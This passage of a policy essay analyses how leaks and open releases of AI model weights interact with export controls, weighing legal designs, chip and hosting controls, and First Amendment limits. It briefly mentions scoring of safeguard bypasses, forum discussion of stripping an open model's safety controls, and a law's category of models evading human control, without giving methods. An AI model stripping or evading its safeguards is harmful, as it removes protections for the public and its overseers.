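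After the June order, Anthropic proposed a way of scoring bypasses that partly accounts for this. The score depends on how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools (including weaker models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily people can find it. A bypass that works on the first try and is widely available online can therefore score high on two of the four criteria even if anyone can get the same help from another model.

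Opportunistic attackers will also find substitutes more easily as open models get easier to use. R Street notes that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to strip its safety controls. Once someone shares a modified version that works with one click, people with no technical skill will have a substitute too. To know whether a control still protects against such people, officials would have to track which models those people use, because benchmark scores and release dates don't show that.

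## Can a rule take account of availability without rewarding those who create it?

A leak or early release lifts controls on other models only if the rule counts it as availability. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to leak or release early by changing which releases count, who decides, and how long the decision takes. They can also control something that publishing a model doesn't affect, such as the chips needed to run it. Most of these ideas have legal precedents, although the older precedents concern secrets, weapons and machinery.

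### Ignoring unauthorised releases

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information in the United States, a leak of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify anything. The words "or similar" rule out the equivalent of a comparison exemption, because a document stays classified even when a similar one has leaked.

Officials may still decide that a leak has made secrecy pointless. The order requires them to declassify information once it no longer meets the standards for classification, one of which is that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Authorised releases are much harder to reverse. An agency can reclassify information it has properly released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. That would not be possible for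 model weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a private company's weights. The rules on arms exports are a closer precedent. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to state explicitly that nobody may put controlled arms data in the public domain without government approval. Data released without approval would remain controlled. Someone who passed it on would break the rules only if they knew the release was unauthorised, but the government could remove that defence by notifying them. The Department said the approval requirement was not new, and the Seattle judge in the Defense Distributed case relied on the same principle in 2018.

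Trade-secret law is less helpful, because it protects information only while it stays secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against Andrew Bunner, who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs. So many copies were online by then that the decryption method had probably lost its protection. The court accepted that an obscure or brief posting might not destroy a secret. A leaker who spreads a file quickly enough can therefore end the owner's legal protection, which this design is supposed to prevent.

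For AI weights, the rule could require that the owner or the government authorise the release. If the owner's consent were necessary, the LLaMA leak would not have counted as publication. WilmerHale noted that the 2025 exemption for open-weight models depended on their licence terms, so officials would have had to check those terms anyway. A company that secretly arranged a leak of its own model would gain nothing unless it admitted authorising the release.

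Requiring government approval would also stop developers from lifting the controls on their own models by publishing them. But it would turn the export rule into a system for licensing publication, which raises constitutional problems.

Both versions are hard to apply to models built on leaked ones. Someone could train leaked weights further and publish the result as their own work. Officials would then have to find out where the model came from, which is difficult if its publisher hides this.

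Ignoring a leak also means that controls sometimes stay on a model when anyone can download a better one, as would have happened with GPT-3 in the earlier LLaMA example. The harm would be much greater if the government also banned people from using leaked weights, because criminals would keep using them while defenders obeyed the ban. A government can instead leave people free to use a leaked model without treating the leak as a reason to lift controls on other companies' models.

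### Leaving AI models out of the baseline

What other AI models offer makes no difference under California's SB 53, however their weights became available. The law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to deal with "catastrophic risk". According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), this excludes risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore disregard the risk of its model explaining a dangerous technique if a textbook already explains it, but not just because a rival's chatbot does.

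A California Legislature analysis lists the exclusion for public information among the amendments to the bill. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill whose text comes from Representative Trahan's office, contains the same exclusion. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, also had an exclusion for public information. It disregarded only models large enough for the bill to cover when determining what was already available, so information from a small open model could still have counted. New York amended its RAISE Act to align some key definitions with California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

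These are safety laws, not export controls, and the exclusion in SB 53 applies only to information. The bill lists three kinds of dangerous conduct: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model evading human control; and a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight. A model that breaks into a network by itself is doing more than giving out information, so the exclusion would not help its developer.

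If an export control used this kind of baseline, no leak, foreign release or rival's publication could lift it. The baseline would also stop small increases in risk from adding up. If each release added 5 percent, as in the earlier example, the second would exceed the limit.

The wording leaves a gap because people post chatbots' answers online. If someone copies a dangerous answer to a forum, a developer could argue that the forum is now a source other than a foundation model. Legislators could close this gap by counting only material published before a fixed date, but the baseline would also exclude later textbooks and research.

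The main drawback is that controls stay on models that are easy to replace. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* says that the risk a new open model adds varies between adversaries. China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend on open ones. The article proposes that developers assess each model against existing capabilities and give the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers. An industry body or government agency would check the developers' assessments. Without this check, developers could choose whatever baseline made their own models look safe.

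### Requiring an official finding

Officials could decide case by case whether a released model is a good enough substitute, as they already do under the foreign-availability procedure. This lets them consider the particular danger, the likely users and the hardware needed to run the model. It also makes releasing a model a less reliable way to end a control.

In the earlier example, a developer gave up $50 million in sales for a 60 percent chance of $200 million in foreign contracts. Suppose officials had to approve decontrol, and this lowered the chance of success to 20 percent and took up half the period in which the contracts would have paid. The expected gain would then be 20 percent of $100 million, or $20 million, which is less than the $50 million in lost sales. The developer would therefore keep its model private even if there were no penalty for publishing it.

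A security override like the one in the 1979 Act would lower the chance of success further. Officials could also refuse to count a model that the applicant had released itself or paid someone else to release. That would address the case of a company that publishes an old model to get controls lifted on a better one, although paying through a trade association might hide the company's role.

The procedure delays the end of a control even when nobody has tried to manipulate the rule. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and a comparable open model appears in July. An automatic exemption would end the control in July, while a four-month procedure would end it in November. If the decision took 16 months, the average the GAO found in the 1980s, the control would last until November of the following year. Open models have recently trailed the frontier by only four to eight months, so the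 closed model would probably be obsolete by then.

A strict deadline would help, but lawmakers would have to choose what happens when officials miss it. If the control lapses, a company with a weak case could win because the agency is short of staff, but if the control continues, officials can refuse an application by never answering it. Agencies already work to short deadlines under classification rules, which give the responsible agency 30 days to decide whether to classify information that a contractor produces and that may need protection. Measuring whether two AI models are interchangeable is harder, but evaluators could at least agree on the tests before an application arrived.

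### Negotiating with the foreign source

Under the 1979 Act, a President who kept a control despite foreign availability had to negotiate with the supplying countries to end that availability. As amended, the Act allowed six months for this. The President could add twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks were making progress and that lifting the control would harm national security. If the foreign supply continued after that, the licence requirement had to end.

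A government could tell a factory to stop selling machines, but nobody can recall published weights, so the talks could only affect the next release. They are also no use against an anonymous leaker.

Negotiation also gets harder as more countries build strong models. If four governments had to agree, and each had an independent 70 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four would agree is about 24 percent. A government might also hold out for a better offer once the others had signed.

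Offering concessions in return for holding back a model could itself reward availability. Suppose Washington let Chinese companies buy more advanced chips if they held back their next model. Beijing would have gained from its companies' earlier releases, and other governments would see that publishing strong models was a way to get concessions. If China adopts its draft export controls, the resulting licensing system will make a promise to hold back a model more credible, and therefore easier to trade for concessions.

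MacCarthy is more optimistic about cooperation. He notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and argues that talks on AI could succeed if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". His proposal to hold every model on the American market to US safety protocols would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate before a release, without paying them to stop. The strength of that incentive depends on how much they value American customers, and in 2026 Chinese models were very popular with American start-ups.

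Eighteen months of negotiation is a long time for a closed model, because a company could release two or three newer models while waiting for each licence exemption. The advantage of a duty to negotiate over an ordinary override is that the government can't keep the control indefinitely while doing nothing about the foreign supply.

### Fixed thresholds and periodic review

A government can also decide in advance which models it will control and revise that decision only at set times. A new release then has no immediate legal effect on other models.

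State AI safety legislation has used training compute, developer revenue and training cost to determine what it covers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law uses the same thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, only new legislation could change the cost threshold.

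SB 53 sets a fixed threshold and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department considers similar thresholds in federal law and international standards and takes input from academics, industry and the open-source community. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with the department's annual report, so a change now needs a legislative vote.

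Someone who wants to influence a review still has a reason to release a model, but the reward is uncertain. If officials are known to review the available models each January, the best time to release one is December. Officials could weaken this incentive by counting only models that have been public for at least six months, though a company that plans ahead could release its model earlier.

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its previous generation. After two gains of that size, a developer could use 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to match the capabilities of a model that had needed 10²⁶. A threshold set at 10²⁶ would then miss models as dangerous as the ones it was written to cover. It would also keep controls on older, less efficient models after much better ones had become freely available.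 A yearly review limits both errors only if legislators act on its advice.

### Controlling hosting, chips and listed companies

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs computing power to run it, and a company that wants to train a better one needs much more. Publishing or leaking a model doesn't lift a control on chips.

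The US government adopted a control of this kind in November 2026. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing chip restrictions. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. A data centre that already has the chips may also need permission before it starts providing such a service, according to the National Law Review.

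The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, summed across a data centre and any centres linked to it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. If a Chinese company rented slightly fewer and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in about four months. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese model released by October 2026, would take about two years, and a run of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years.

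The rule could therefore slow the largest training runs without blocking smaller ones. Chip exporters must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this evidence, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. But chips inside the United States have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover computing power rented there. The rule also can't stop a company from training on chips made in China.

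BIS may lack the legal authority for part of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not itself an export. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says that existing rules have prohibited some of these services since 2023, which gives companies that relied on the older advice a reason to object.

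Regulators could also restrict the hosting of models. MacCarthy argues that dangerous models should not stay on the market after failing a safety assessment, and that an American ban could apply to Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would only stop legitimate users, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that bans on guns and other dangerous things are useful even though some criminals ignore them.

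Whether he is right depends largely on the size of the model. Few people own the 64 or more processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so a ban on hosting it would keep most Americans from using it. A ban would do much less to restrict a model that runs on a laptop. Attackers could also use a foreign host, which is why MacCarthy thinks a ban would need cooperation from China.

The government can also restrict dealings with particular companies. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Cremean (2026) includes it among the catch-all controls that Congress expanded in the 2018 export control law. Putting a Chinese developer on the list could cut off its supply of chips. It would not by itself stop Americans from using weights the developer had already published, because published weights are generally not subject to the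 EAR.

Listing a developer could still hurt its business. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving its models away to sell the products and services around them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns American companies that how they interact with a Chinese model can already put them at risk of breaking export rules. Sending controlled technical data to a Chinese company's hosted service would be an obvious example. Running the same model on an office computer would avoid that transfer, so this kind of restriction may lead careful customers to download open weights rather than stop using the model.

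### How the designs affect each actor

The table shows how each design applies to the four actors from the incentive argument. The self-publisher releases its own model to escape a control, and the first mover publishes before a control takes effect.

| Design | Leaker | Self-publisher | Foreign developer | First mover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unauthorised releases | Cannot lift controls | Needs government approval in the strict version; otherwise unaffected | Authorised releases still count | Keeps the benefit of a lawful early release | Ignores copies that criminals already have |
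| Leave AI models out of the baseline | Cannot free other models | Cannot free its closed models | Cannot free American models | Can free only the model it publishes | Keeps controls on models with good substitutes |
| Require an official finding | Officials can refuse to count the leak | Smaller and later reward | Officials can refuse to count the release | No automatic reward | Delay and unpredictable decisions |
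| Negotiate first | No effect, since nobody can recall the file | No effect on domestic releases | May hold back the next model, or demand payment for doing so | May publish before talks finish | Up to 18 months of delay, and possible concessions |
| Fixed thresholds with review | No effect before the next review | May publish just before a review | May influence the next review | Can still publish before the threshold takes effect | Thresholds that no longer match the danger |
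| Control other points | The file spreads, but chip and hosting controls remain | Same | May lack chips for its next model | Same as for the leaker | Checks on customers, lost business and legal disputes |

The designs can be combined. Officials could leave leaked models out of the baseline, make a finding about authorised ones, and keep separate controls on chips whatever they decided. The first two parts would deal with different routes to a substitute, and the chip controls would still work if officials misjudged one of those routes. But each added part would give a company another agency decision to wait for.

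### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

Requiring government approval before publication would directly stop a developer from publishing a model to escape a control, but it would be the design most likely to fail in an American court. Courts presume that a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication, is unconstitutional. To make a researcher get a licence before publishing a scientific paper, the government would need an exceptionally strong reason, such as an imminent threat to national security.

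It is unclear whether model weights have the same protection. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transmission of weights because of what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is much more expressive.

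Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", because developers make them from human expression and they reproduce expressive activity. Under that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would have to show that the restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. The author accepts that governments can regulate AI systems, but wants them to be precise about which part they are regulating.

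The functional argument seems stronger for the weights than for the papers and code that usually come with them, since nobody can learn an idea by reading a list of a trillion numbers. A licensing rule that also covered training methods would run into the same problem as the encryption controls in the *Bernstein* case.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Such protections could include clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. They would make it harder for officials to delay a release until it no longer mattered. But officials would also have to judge a model's danger quickly and defend that judgement in public, even though some of the evidence might be classified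 or too dangerous to disclose.

A government can avoid much of this dispute by leaving publication free but not accepting it as grounds for lifting controls on other models. Requiring a licence for a private transfer of weights to one foreign customer is also easier to defend than banning publication. But this approach leaves the original publication exemption in place, which is still a reason to publish.

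CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified a reason for foreign developers to publish their weights under the 2025 rule. If they trained an advanced model on American-controlled hardware, its weights came under US export controls unless they published them. CSIS warned that countries outside the group of closest allies might turn to open models as an "escape hatch". A foreign developer could therefore have an incentive to publish even though lifting controls on American companies would only help its competitors. Washington could remove that incentive by giving up control over models trained abroad, but foreign developers could then send closed weights anywhere without an American licence.
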